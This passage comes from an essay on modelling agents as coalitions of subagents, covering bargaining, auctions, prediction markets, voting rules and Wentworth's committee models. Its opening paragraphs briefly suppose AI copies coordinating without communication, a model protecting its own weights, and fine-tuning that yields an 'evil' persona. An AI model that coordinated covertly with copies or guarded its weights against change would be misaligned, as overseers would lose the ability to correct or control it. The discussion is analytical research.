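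The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. In Beckmann and Butlin's account of his view, only the transcript and the weights connect one step to the next, and the apparent conversation partner is an illusion. They reply that a model also carries forward the results of its earlier internal processing. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicting what follows the 101st token (a word or piece of a word) draws on 64,000 streams of such information. This matters for whether a mind persists, but to predict behaviour it is enough that the copy keeps pursuing the same task from one message to the next, however it does so.

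Personas help to explain what happens across conversations. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave models a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts. Someone who looked at each conversation separately would miss the pattern. But *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that two agents can have the same persona and build up different memories, and that an agent may keep its history when its underlying model changes. Doubrovinski's way of separating identical patterns helps to tell such agents apart. If a user tells one copy a secret, a copy in another conversation normally has no access to it, so the copies are two agents with the same persona.

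Within a conversation, the running copy is the best candidate for the agent, and its persona describes what it wants. Beckmann and Butlin also defend views that give the persona a larger role, and they allow that no single answer may be clearly correct. The copies might sometimes act as one agent. Kulveit argues that similar systems could coordinate without communicating, because each can treat its own inclinations as evidence of what the others will do. To illustrate this, he suggests trying to make your right hand fight your left with toothpicks, which is hard to do for real because each side knows too much about the other.

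Training can also change where one agent ends and another begins. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes how developers could have two models, Claude and GPT, take turns responding and reward them as a single player. The models would have separate weights but a shared goal, so the causal test would merge them into one agent. *The Artificial Self* adds that an AI's model of itself affects its behaviour. If that is right, a system that identified with its weights might try to protect them, while one that identified with its persona might not mind if another model took over that persona.

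Lawyers need to know what counts as one agent, because someone has to be responsible when an AI causes harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property and make contracts, so the AIs that controlled one would have a reason to share it only with AIs that had the same goals. The paper predicts that AIs would therefore sort themselves into units that a court could treat as single agents. This prediction assumes that AIs can tell which others share their goals. If it came true, the number of agents would depend partly on which AIs were willing to share an A-corp.

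## Choosing how the parts decide together

If a woman contains a planner and a sleeper, we can't predict when she will get up without knowing the rule they use to choose an action.

The rule also affects whether the parts have a reason to be honest. A rule is incentive-compatible if each part does best by reporting its aims and beliefs truthfully. Misreporting can happen even within one mind. For example, the part of Eric that exhausts him so that he doesn't have to keep his promises is, in effect, misreporting how tired he is.

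### Handing over control

The simplest rule is a switch that puts one part in charge at a time. The switch might depend on the time of day or how tired the woman is. The part in charge does what it likes, however much the other part stands to lose. The woman behaves like one consistent agent until control passes, and like a different one afterwards. If a switch explains why she oversleeps, she should oversleep as often on the day of a job interview as on any other day, unless the interview itself changes which part is in charge.

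With a switch, the parts can't make a binding deal, so each uses its turn to restrict what the other can do. This is how the woman ends up paying her brother ten pounds for nothing. What controls the switch also needs explaining. If it always selects the part that will do most for her life as a whole, the switch has aims of its own and is the one making the decisions. To avoid this, it has to depend on something cruder, such as the clock.

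A modeller could instead leave the strongest part in charge permanently. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) discusses the equivalent rule for someone unsure which moral theory is true, which is to always follow the one she finds most likely. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism, which tells her to maximise everyone's welfare, and 10 per cent confident in egoism, which tells her to look after herself. If she divides the 90 per cent equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9 per cent and she follows egoism instead. The same can happen with subagents. A single work subagent may be stronger than a fear of dogs, but if the modeller divides it into several motives, each may be weaker than the fear.

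### Adding up what the parts want

Under a weighted sum, the modeller multiplies each part's utility by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the action with the highest total. The prediction now depends on how much each part stands to gain or lose. A small reward for getting up should make a difference only on mornings when the planner and the sleeper are almost evenly matched.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has no alternative if it meets certain conditions. The members and the group must all be expected utility maximisers, and they must agree on the probabilities. If no member prefers lottery B to lottery A, the group must not prefer B either, and if some member also prefers A, the group must prefer A. There are then positive weights such that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

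U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first member's utility, w₁ is its weight, and so on. The reasoning is fairly short. The group has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. An even chance of two lotteries gives each member an expected utility halfway between the two, and it must do the same for the group. Only a weighted sum, give or take a constant, behaves like this for every mixture. The theorem doesn't provide the weights, and since utilities have no common unit, the members' preferences don't either.

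Ngo argues that a group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities is too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each values the tenth as much as the first. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, giving her everything scores 5.1, an even split scores 5 and giving him everything scores 4.9, so she gets it all. If we swap the weights, he gets it all. With equal weights, every division scores the same, so a tiny bribe could decide who gets the cake. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for all ten, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Whoever got no cake would also have good reason to back out.

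One reply is that people who valued cake this way would be happy to gamble, since an even chance of ten cakes is worth five to them. And if each extra cake is worth less than the last, the problem mostly disappears. When utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give Alice and Bob five each, and doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two. Ngo accepts this but thinks the arrangement fails as soon as the bargaining is less than ideal. Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about how much it takes to provide them with cake, and either has a reason to leave on learning that they won't get any more.

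Wants such as sleep are more like the second case, since the first hour of sleep is worth more than the ninth. Weighted sums work less well when there are only a few distinct options. Suppose the planner scores an evening of work at 10 and going straight to bed at 1, while the sleeper scores work at 1 and bed at 10. Both score working until nine and then going to bed at 6. If the two weights add up to 1, this compromise has the highest weighted sum only when the planner's weight is between 4/9 and 5/9. If both scored it at 5, it would never have the highest sum.

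Newberry and Ord count this preference for extremes against weighted sums. But a coin toss between the two extremes would give each part 5.5 on average, so both would prefer it to a compromise worth 5 if they could trust each other to honour the result. More seriously, a part with extreme utilities can dominate the sum. A part that considered a spider in the bath worse than losing her job would control many of the woman's decisions, even with a small weight.

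### Bargaining

In bargaining, the outcome depends on what each part would get if they failed to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. If the planner and the sleeper would both get 0 without a deal, the compromise worth 6 to each has a product of 36, compared with 10 for either extreme and 30.25 for the coin toss. Changing the unit of one part's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so nobody has to decide how to convert the planner's utility into the sleeper's.

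The fallback can greatly affect the deal. If Alice would get four of the ten cakes without a deal and Bob none, the product (x − 4)(10 − x), where x is Alice's share, is highest when she gets seven. The sleeper also has a good fallback at six in the morning, because it gets what it wants if nothing happens. Moving the clock across the room makes that fallback worse, so the parts might now agree on half past six, even though what each wants hasn't changed. The drawback is that each part gains by making the other's fallback worse, so the parts may waste a lot of effort on threats.

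A group that bargains like this can break the independence condition, under which mixing the same third prize into two lotteries never reverses their order. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as relatively uncontroversial. Garrabrant argues that rational agents can reject independence for the sake of fairness, and gives the example of a couple deciding where to live. Bob's preference for Boston is stronger than Alice's for Atlanta. He also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. These utilities fit the story:

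| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

With only Atlanta and Boston to choose from, the products of Alice's and Bob's utilities are 3 and 4, so they pick Boston. Now they make a plan that includes an 80% chance of an offer in California. If Atlanta is their second choice, Alice expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, a product of about 11.5. If Boston is, she expects 1 and he expects 8.8, a product of 8.8. They therefore plan on Atlanta if the offer doesn't come. Bob already has a good chance of getting his best outcome, so the plan favors Alice in the remaining cases.

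The standard objection is that a swindler could take advantage of them by charging a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston once the offer has fallen through. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they are keeping to the plan they made when California was still possible. But Bob, at least, would now be happier in Boston. If he could pay Alice to move there, both might be better off, so the example works only if no such payment is possible.

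Independence still holds if "Atlanta after Bob's offer fell through" counts as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", but redefining outcomes this way would make almost any pattern of choices consistent with independence.

Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for people to treat their own competing wants this way. This approach predicts that if the woman enters a draw for a week's holiday and loses, she will be more willing to work that weekend than if she had never entered, because the part of her that wants rest has had its chance. Under a weighted sum, entering and losing the draw would make no difference.

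### Auctions

Bargaining works best when the parts know what the others want, and they may have to ask. Suppose one part of the woman wants to spend the evening finishing a report, another wants to see friends, and a third wants to rest. They value control of the evening at 5, 8 and 6 respectively, and each scores the other two plans at 0. If she follows the plan with the highest average score, she sees friends, which averages 2.67, compared with 2 for rest and 1.67 for the report. But the part that wants rest can win by claiming 9, with no penalty for exaggerating. The part that wants to see friends can then claim 10, and soon the scores no longer show how much each part values the evening.

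A second-price auction removes this temptation. The highest bidder gets the evening but pays the second-highest bid. If every part bids honestly, the part that wants to see friends wins, pays 6 and comes out 2 ahead. If it bid 7, it would still win and pay 6, and if it bid below 6, it would lose the evening. The part that wants rest could win only by bidding more than 8, and would then pay 8 for something worth 6 to it. A part's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it cannot do better than bid its true value. If winners paid their own bids, the part that wants to see friends would do best to guess the second-highest bid and offer slightly more.

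The parts need something to bid with, such as a limited stock of influence that they could otherwise save for another evening. An auction model then predicts that the part with the most at stake usually wins, and that winning weakens it for a while. But a part that has spent its influence can lose an evening that matters enormously to it. Parts can also collude. If the part that wants rest agreed to stay out, the winner would give up 5 instead of 6 and could share the difference.

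### An economy of small programs

*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes a learning program called the Hayek Machine, which uses auctions. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version, in which many small programs bid for control of a simulated world. Each program works out what it would do and bids its estimate of the result's value, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and then sells control to the next winner.

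Suppose one program buys control for 2, does some useful work and sells control to a second program for 5. The second program does more work and sells control for 9 to a third, which finishes the job and collects a reward of 10 from the world. The three programs make profits of 3, 4 and 1, so the market pays programs for early steps even when the benefits come much later. Rich programs produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and the system deletes programs that lose too much money.

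Baum and Durdanovic started with random code and gave the system the task of copying a stack of coloured blocks. It could pick up only the top block of a stack, had just three stacks to work with, and earned a reward only for a perfect copy. In the best run, it learned to solve almost 90 per cent of problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods at the time could handle at most eight blocks. The population of programs came to include a few that cleared away wrong blocks, about a thousand that stacked new ones, and some that signalled when the copy was finished.

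To get this result, Baum and Durdanovic had given the programs a function that counted how many blocks were already right. Without it, the system managed stacks of about 50 blocks. When they added an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, the system discovered the counting function, but it ran so slowly that after a week it could reliably solve only 20-block problems. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum (1999) reports a version that could solve block problems of any size but needed rewards for partial progress. On Rubik's cube, the later system learned to put about ten pieces in place and then stopped improving.

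The system's performance also depended on the market's rules. When the winner was drawn at random, with odds weighted by the bids, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks. When programs could create money, they learned to do that instead of solving the problem. When money drained away too fast, the system went back to behaving almost randomly. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that everything of value must have an owner and every payment must have a recipient. A mind that runs on auctions would presumably need equally strict accounting, but nobody has shown that brains have it.

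### Bids in the brain

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select actions. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how this works in the lamprey, a simple fish. Different brain regions send the basal ganglia "bids" for different actions, and the strongest bid determines what the fish does next. When a predator is near, the region responsible for fleeing sends a very strong bid. Sotala applies a similar model to people, in which signals looping back from the basal ganglia allow a strong bid to suppress its rivals until one action dominates.

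Researchers who see the brain mainly as a prediction machine interpret the same signals as evidence. In their view, the lamprey's fleeing region sends very strong evidence that fleeing is best, and the basal ganglia weigh it against evidence from other regions. The two readings are more similar than they look, because a market can be a way to weigh evidence. Both explain why a drinker may keep drinking despite good reasons to stop, and stop only once those reasons become overwhelming.

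But in an auction, the winner has to pay. If the brain region that controls fleeing in the lamprey wins and is just as strong a moment later, it has given nothing up, and its "bid" is just the strength of its signal. To show that the brain runs something like a real auction, researchers would have to find that winning uses up a region's influence, and that this isn't just fatigue.

### Markets for beliefs

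The parts may also disagree about facts. Averaging their estimates is a poor solution because a part can gain by misreporting its estimate to offset the others. Ngo prefers a prediction market, in which the parts trade shares that pay a pound if a statement turns out to be true. The share price then serves as the whole agent's probability that the statement is true. A part that thinks a statement is 60 per cent likely will buy at 40 pence and expect to make 20 pence a share. Parts that are often wrong lose money and so lose influence on the price.

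A market also encourages the parts to remove contradictions. Suppose a share in "she will work until midnight" costs 80 pence and a share in "she will be asleep by ten" costs 70 pence. They can't both happen, so a part that sells one of each takes in £1.50 and pays out at most £1. Parts will keep selling until the two prices add up to no more than £1.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses such a market to deal with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally certain of everything that follows logically, including distant digits of π that nobody has worked out. The paper's method, often called Garrabrant induction, requires only that the market's prices never let a trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly make unlimited profits while risking a limited loss. The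 paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition. If nobody can find a quick way to predict the later digits of π, for example, the algorithm learns to give each one about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market whose shares paid out only when someone proved a statement would estimate whether the statement is provable, not whether it is true. Garrabrant induction therefore considers what a trader's shares could be worth in every case that is logically consistent with the proofs so far. This allows a statement that nobody can prove or disprove to have a sensible price.

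Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, most of its guarantees apply only in the very long run, and it does not make decisions.

### Auctions for plans

Ngo thinks prediction markets are the wrong way to choose actions. A part that expects a dinner party to happen can profit by predicting any detail of it, but a part that wants the party to happen needs simultaneous control over inviting the guests, buying the food and staying in that evening. There is also a risk of sabotage, because a part with shares in "she will hate the party" can make money by ensuring that she does.

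Ngo turns to a different framework for choosing actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces a series of decisions and has many hypotheses about what to do. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. It bids the amount it promises, up to the limit of its current wealth. The winning hypothesis pays its bid, the agent takes the recommended action, and the hypothesis receives the resulting reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon cannot bid enough to win again.

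Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so one with no money can eventually afford to try again. Similarly, a person might take up jogging again after a few years, find it no better than she remembered, and wait even longer before the next attempt.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent stops overestimating its rewards on average, and learns to do at least as well as any option whose guaranteed reward it can easily work out. Both results hold only in the long run, and the agent considers only the reward for the current decision. The winner pays its own bid, so a hypothesis designed to maximize its own money would have a reason to promise slightly less reward than its estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a second-price auction would work just as well.

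### Votes for values

The parts may also disagree about what matters. A market can't settle this, because no later event shows which part was right. Ngo instead borrows a voting system from Newberry and Ord, who designed it for people unsure which moral theory is true. They imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

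In their main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives a 40 per cent probability to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours pork pie. She gives 30 per cent to a view that cares about pigs but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10 per cent to one that cares about all animals, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20 per cent goes to a rule against eating pork, which permits the linguine or the curry. If she followed her most likely theory, she would have the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible.

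Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates would rank it first, but none strongly objects to it. If nobody negotiated, the pie would have a 40 per cent chance of winning. Most of the delegates would hate that result, so they have a reason to offer the pie's supporters something in return for their votes. Even small groups have something to offer, because every vote changes the odds.

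A random draw could still select an option that almost everyone dislikes. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest having the delegates negotiate as if a draw will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord can assume that imaginary delegates never notice the deception, but real subagents that learn from experience probably would, and the larger ones would then stop making concessions.

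A parliament's preferences can also be circular. If three equal groups of delegates rank three options in different orders, two thirds can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so a person run by such a parliament could keep switching between options. Delegates who consider one decision at a time also miss trades that would suit everyone, such as giving way on dinner in return for a say in where to live, but considering a whole life at once makes the problem too complicated to solve. Ngo adds that delegates who expect to bargain have a reason to start with extreme demands.

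When the parts compete for something they can share, they may not need to vote. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who divide their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each one. A woman could divide a free weekend between work and rest in the same way.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

Ngo's theory of coalitional agency combines these three rules. The parts bet on what is true, bid for control of actions and vote on values. The whole agent's beliefs are the prices in its market, and its goals are the results of its votes.

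Ngo also suggests why parts might end up with these rules. They can't foresee every choice they will face, so they do better to bargain over how to decide than over what to do. Two people can agree on "I cut, you choose", for example, before they know which cakes they will have to divide. Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers bargaining over such procedures would often arrive at something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. He has not proved this, and the best support he offers is a result by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which suggests that parties with different beliefs should bet their influence on the outcome, so that those who predict well gain power.

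Before settling on a voting system, Ngo sketched a design that linked betting, bidding and voting through a single currency. Parts earn money through good predictions and successful actions, and spend some of it on votes. A rich part can then vote for whatever it already finds easy, collect the rewards and stay rich. Ngo thinks other parts would usually compete those profits away, but he accepts that a part sometimes does stay rich this way, as when someone joins a cult and then looks only for evidence that the cult is right.

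Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) work out part of the mathematics in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the outcome's probability. To get the whole agent's probability for each outcome, they raise each part's probability to the power of that part's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A part benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

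Suppose the planner gives 80 per cent to working until nine, 19 per cent to working all evening and 1 per cent to going straight to bed, and the sleeper swaps the last two figures. With equal weights, multiplying gives about 90, 5 and 5 per cent. Each part's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because each part has nearly ruled out the option it likes least. Averaging gives 80, 10 and 10 per cent, which lowers expected utility to −0.81 for both.

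Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one part without harming another, and that multiplying can't either when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can benefit every part, although some sets of parts are incompatible whatever their weights. The result about averaging is awkward for Ngo's vote on values, because a random ballot without prior bargaining is equivalent to averaging. Any gain that doesn't harm another part would therefore have to come from the bargaining. Lee and colleagues also show that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a woman may be better off in a choir even if the part of her that wants quiet evenings is worse off.

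Critics doubt that agents need to be coalitions. A simple chess program has a fixed goal and searches for moves that achieve it, without any subagents. If every agent consisted of smaller agents, the division would never end. Ngo replies that it ends with parts whose jobs are very small, such as picking up a cup, and that coalitions matter for agents that have to learn new concepts. One part may be unable to find a flaw in another's clever plan but still know that similar plans usually fail, and a good decision rule should take that warning into account.

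The critics also consider coalitions unstable, because the parts could choose a leader at random and obey it, which would make the whole an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Ngo answers that this is a bad deal for the parts. In the evening example, a random leader gives the planner and the sleeper 5.5 each on average, while the compromise gives them 6 each. But a compromise that is better for everyone can still collapse if one part seizes control, which Ngo compares to countries falling into dictatorship. He agrees that the theory needs much more mathematical structure, including an account of which coalitions bargaining parts would form and under what conditions.

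For now, a modeller has to choose a rule that suits the conflict. The veto rule in the table suits parts that will not give up what they already have.

| Inner conflict | Rule to try first | What one should then see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants that take over at different times | Switch | Reversals when control passes, whatever the stakes | Parts undo each other's work |
| Wants that one can satisfy by degrees | Weighted sum | Small incentives tip close decisions | Rewards exaggeration |
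| Wants that can obstruct each other | Bargaining | Better fallbacks win more concessions | Encourages threats |
| Several wants competing for one evening | Second-price auction | Winners are weaker for a while afterwards | Parts can run out of influence |
| Disagreement about facts | Prediction market | Parts that predict well gain influence | Works poorly if nothing ever settles the question |
| Disagreement about what matters | Random ballot after bargaining | Compromises that few parts rank first | Choices can go round in a circle |
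| Reluctance to give anything up | Veto rule | She keeps whatever she already has | Blocks changes that would help most parts |

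## When a group of subagents acts as one decision-maker

The woman's employer needs to know only whether her choices fit together well enough to treat her as one decision-maker, not which rule her parts follow. In decision theory, they do if a single utility function predicts them. If her parts maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires of any group that meets its conditions, the sum is a utility function, and an outsider can ignore the parts. If the planner and the sleeper take turns in control, no single function fits what she does both at bedtime and at six. Whether she counts as one decision-maker under the veto rule is harder to judge, and Wentworth has argued for both answers.

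### Committees and missing preferences

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth describes a pizza committee with two members. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushroom, so the committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth draws the committee's preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each pizza to every pizza the committee would swap it for. Arrows run from plain to the other three pizzas, and from pepperoni and mushroom to the pizza with both. No arrow connects pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth counts preferences as consistent if the arrows never form a loop, because an agent with a loop in its preferences could pay for a series of swaps and end up with the pizza it started with.

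We could still number the pizzas so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one, such as plain 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. But these numbers wrongly predict that the committee will swap pepperoni for mushroom. If we exchange the 1 and the 2, they wrongly predict that it will swap mushroom for pepperoni. Either numbering represents a firm refusal to swap as a preference that nobody has discovered yet.

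Wentworth solves this by giving each pizza one number per member. Plain becomes (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both (1, 1), and the committee accepts a swap only if neither number falls. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members that can reproduce a given graph its order dimension. A single member would rank every pizza against every other, so this graph needs two. Adding olives gives eight pizzas and an order dimension of three, provided no topping makes up for the loss of another.

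The order dimension can be much smaller than the number of things an agent wants. Suppose a collector owns one of a hundred paintings and, whichever one it is, would refuse to swap it for any of the others. Two subagents can reproduce this behavior if one ranks the paintings in some order and the other ranks them in reverse, because every swap then results in a painting that one of them ranks lower. The order dimension is 2 whether the collector has a hundred separate attachments or just dislikes change.

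A reader commenting on *Why Subagents?* doubted that real minds need unanimous agreement, since groups of parts often seem to fight for control. Another replied that only some parts are strong enough to block a given decision, and that these look like a committee with vetoes if you ignore the rest. That makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because someone who can decide after the event which parts were strong enough to count can make a committee fit almost anything.

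Wentworth's result covers only choices between certain outcomes. He conjectured that it extends to choices under uncertainty, with a committee of expected utility maximisers. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) had already given a partial answer, for preferences at a single moment. Nau dropped completeness from a standard set of conditions for expected utility under uncertainty. The remaining preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities, which works like a committee whose members must all agree. The set includes every weighted average of its members, so it is infinite if it has more than one. Nau also needs an extra condition to separate each member's beliefs from its values. Without it, how much a member values an outcome can depend on what turns out to be true.

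### Wealth as a hidden state

Wentworth arrived at the idea of committees by thinking about financial markets. Economists sometimes describe a market by a representative agent, a single imagined utility maximiser whose choices match those of the whole group. Wentworth argued that a market generally has no representative agent, because its behaviour depends on who owns how much, which can't be inferred from prices alone.

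A very small market has two investors, Priya and Tom, who start with £100 each and trade with outsiders. Priya keeps all her money in shares. Tom keeps half in shares and half in cash, and restores the balance whenever the price changes. Together they start with £150 of shares, or 75 per cent of their wealth. Then the share price doubles. Priya now has £200 and Tom has £150, so he sells £25 of shares to hold £75 in shares and £75 in cash. When the price halves again, Priya is back to £100, but Tom has £37.50 in shares and £75 in cash, a total of £112.50. He buys shares until he has £56.25 of each. The price is back where it started, but shares now make up only 73.5 per cent of the pair's wealth.

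No utility function over prices and portfolios would predict this, because the group holds two different portfolios at the same price. The division of wealth is a hidden state, something inside the system that affects its choices and changes as it acts. Tom won't give Priya money to restore the old division, and she wouldn't have given him money to create the new one. So as a group they have no preference between the two divisions and keep whichever one they have.

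The same method works for other preferences that depend on the past. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, one for each way of getting there. Nobody in New York can change where they came from, so a preference between the two states would never affect a choice, and a committee can represent the remaining preferences.

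Splitting states can explain away almost any odd choice, so it's worth doing only when there is some other reason to believe in the hidden state. In a market there is such a reason, because investors have accounts that an auditor could read. In an auction model of the mind, the hidden state would be how much influence each subagent has left to spend, but nobody has found a way to measure that. If winning one evening leaves the part that wants to see friends weaker on the next, the woman could make different choices on two evenings that look the same from outside.

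### Contracts that complete preferences

Wentworth changed his mind when Nate Soares, another AI researcher, pointed out that he had let the members of a committee trade but not sign contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell explain the problem with a second pizza example, in which the two of them have to share. They give the pizzas these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
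|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza and will trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and mushroom or between anchovy and pepperoni. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other, which can't be true because both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

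Suppose that half the time the pair start with mushroom and are offered anchovy once, and half the time they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni once. If both can veto trades, they always keep what they have. David averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0, and John averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Now suppose they sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with probability 0.4. The chance of ending up with mushroom falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Anchovy gains 0.2 from mushroom and loses 0.2 to pepperoni, so it stays at 0.5. The averages become

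David: 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2

John: 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7.

Each gains 0.2, because the only overall effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni. If both always gave up their vetoes, each would gain 0.5.

Giving up the vetoes completely doesn't always work. Suppose the pair start with anchovy three times out of four. If both always waive, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25, because he gives way three times as often as John, so he won't sign. But if John always waives and David waives one time in three, anchovy stays at 75 per cent and both men gain 0.25. This is why Wentworth and Lorell let the contract randomize whether each man waives. More waiving by John makes anchovy more common and more waiving by David makes it less common, so some pair of waiving probabilities always leaves its frequency unchanged.

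Their general argument applies whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, which they call strong incompleteness. In the earlier job example, A is one job, B is the same job with a hundred pounds more, and C is a different job that the person can't rank against either. With strong incompleteness, a contract of the same kind can replace some A with B and leave C as common as before. Without it, the options fall into tiers, with no preferences within a tier and a clear order between tiers, so numbering the tiers gives a utility function. Groups that keep signing contracts until no such gains are left will therefore end up as utility maximisers.

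By this standard, the original pizza committee already had a utility function, which assigns 0 to plain pizza, 1 to either single topping and 2 to both. The committee keeps whichever single topping it has, as an indifferent person might if swapping were too much trouble. Offering a pound with the swap would persuade the indifferent person, but it wouldn't persuade the committee to give up pepperoni if one member valued pepperoni at more than a pound. Once the outcomes include money, the committee is strongly incomplete too.

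Both men expect to gain when they sign, but each swap makes one of them worse off. In the swap from mushroom to anchovy, John loses 1 and David gains 2. In the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, David loses 1 and John gains 2. Whoever is about to lose would like to back out, so somebody has to enforce the contract. Two owners of a company could put such promises in a shareholder agreement and enforce them in court, but the planner and the sleeper have no court. Ainslie's personal rules may be the closest thing a mind has to a contract, and they hold only as long as the person expects to keep them.

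### Planning ahead without a contract

Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen object that agents can avoid such losses without completing their preferences. Thornley writes in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that they can follow a policy that never leaves them with something worse than they could have had. Petersen gives such a policy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) and attributes the losses to a short-sighted veto rule, under which an agent considers only the next offer and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative.

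Wentworth and Lorell admit that their own pair similarly ignores the future when trading but thinks about it carefully when signing the contract. They reply that this can still be realistic if something else, such as evolution or a designer, shapes the preferences beforehand.

Petersen's rule compares whole plans. Suppose a woman can't rank accounting against teaching, even if the salary changes by a few hundred pounds. She can accept an accounting job at £30,000 now, or wait and then choose between a teaching job and the same accounting job at £30,100. If she only looked one step ahead, she might take the £30,000 job. Petersen's rule excludes that choice because she could get the same job at £30,100 by waiting. After waiting, she can still choose either job. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events intervene.

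If the salaries are reversed, the accounting job pays £30,100 today and £30,000 later. Under Petersen's rule, if she turns down today's job, she can't take the £30,000 one later, because she could have had £100 more. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to policies like this. He thinks she has no reason to rule out either remaining job, since the £30,100 job is gone by the time she has to choose, and teaching isn't better than accounting at £30,000. But the rule only settles choices that her preferences leave open, so she never has to act against them, and an agent that follows it will do no worse than one without gaps in its preferences. Whether the agent has a good reason to follow the rule matters less for predicting what it will do.

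Applied to the pizzas, with equal chances of starting with mushroom or anchovy, this rule would compare four plans.

| Who gives up his veto | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| John only | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| David only | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A single agent with the same incomplete preferences as the pair would rule out only the plan in which neither gives up his veto, because it is worse for both than the plan in which both give up theirs. It could choose any of the other three without a contract. As Petersen points out, a group of members who trade with each other is not the same as one agent whose preferences have gaps. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni when the offer comes, so he needs something to hold him to the plan, whereas an agent with no preference between them can just follow it.

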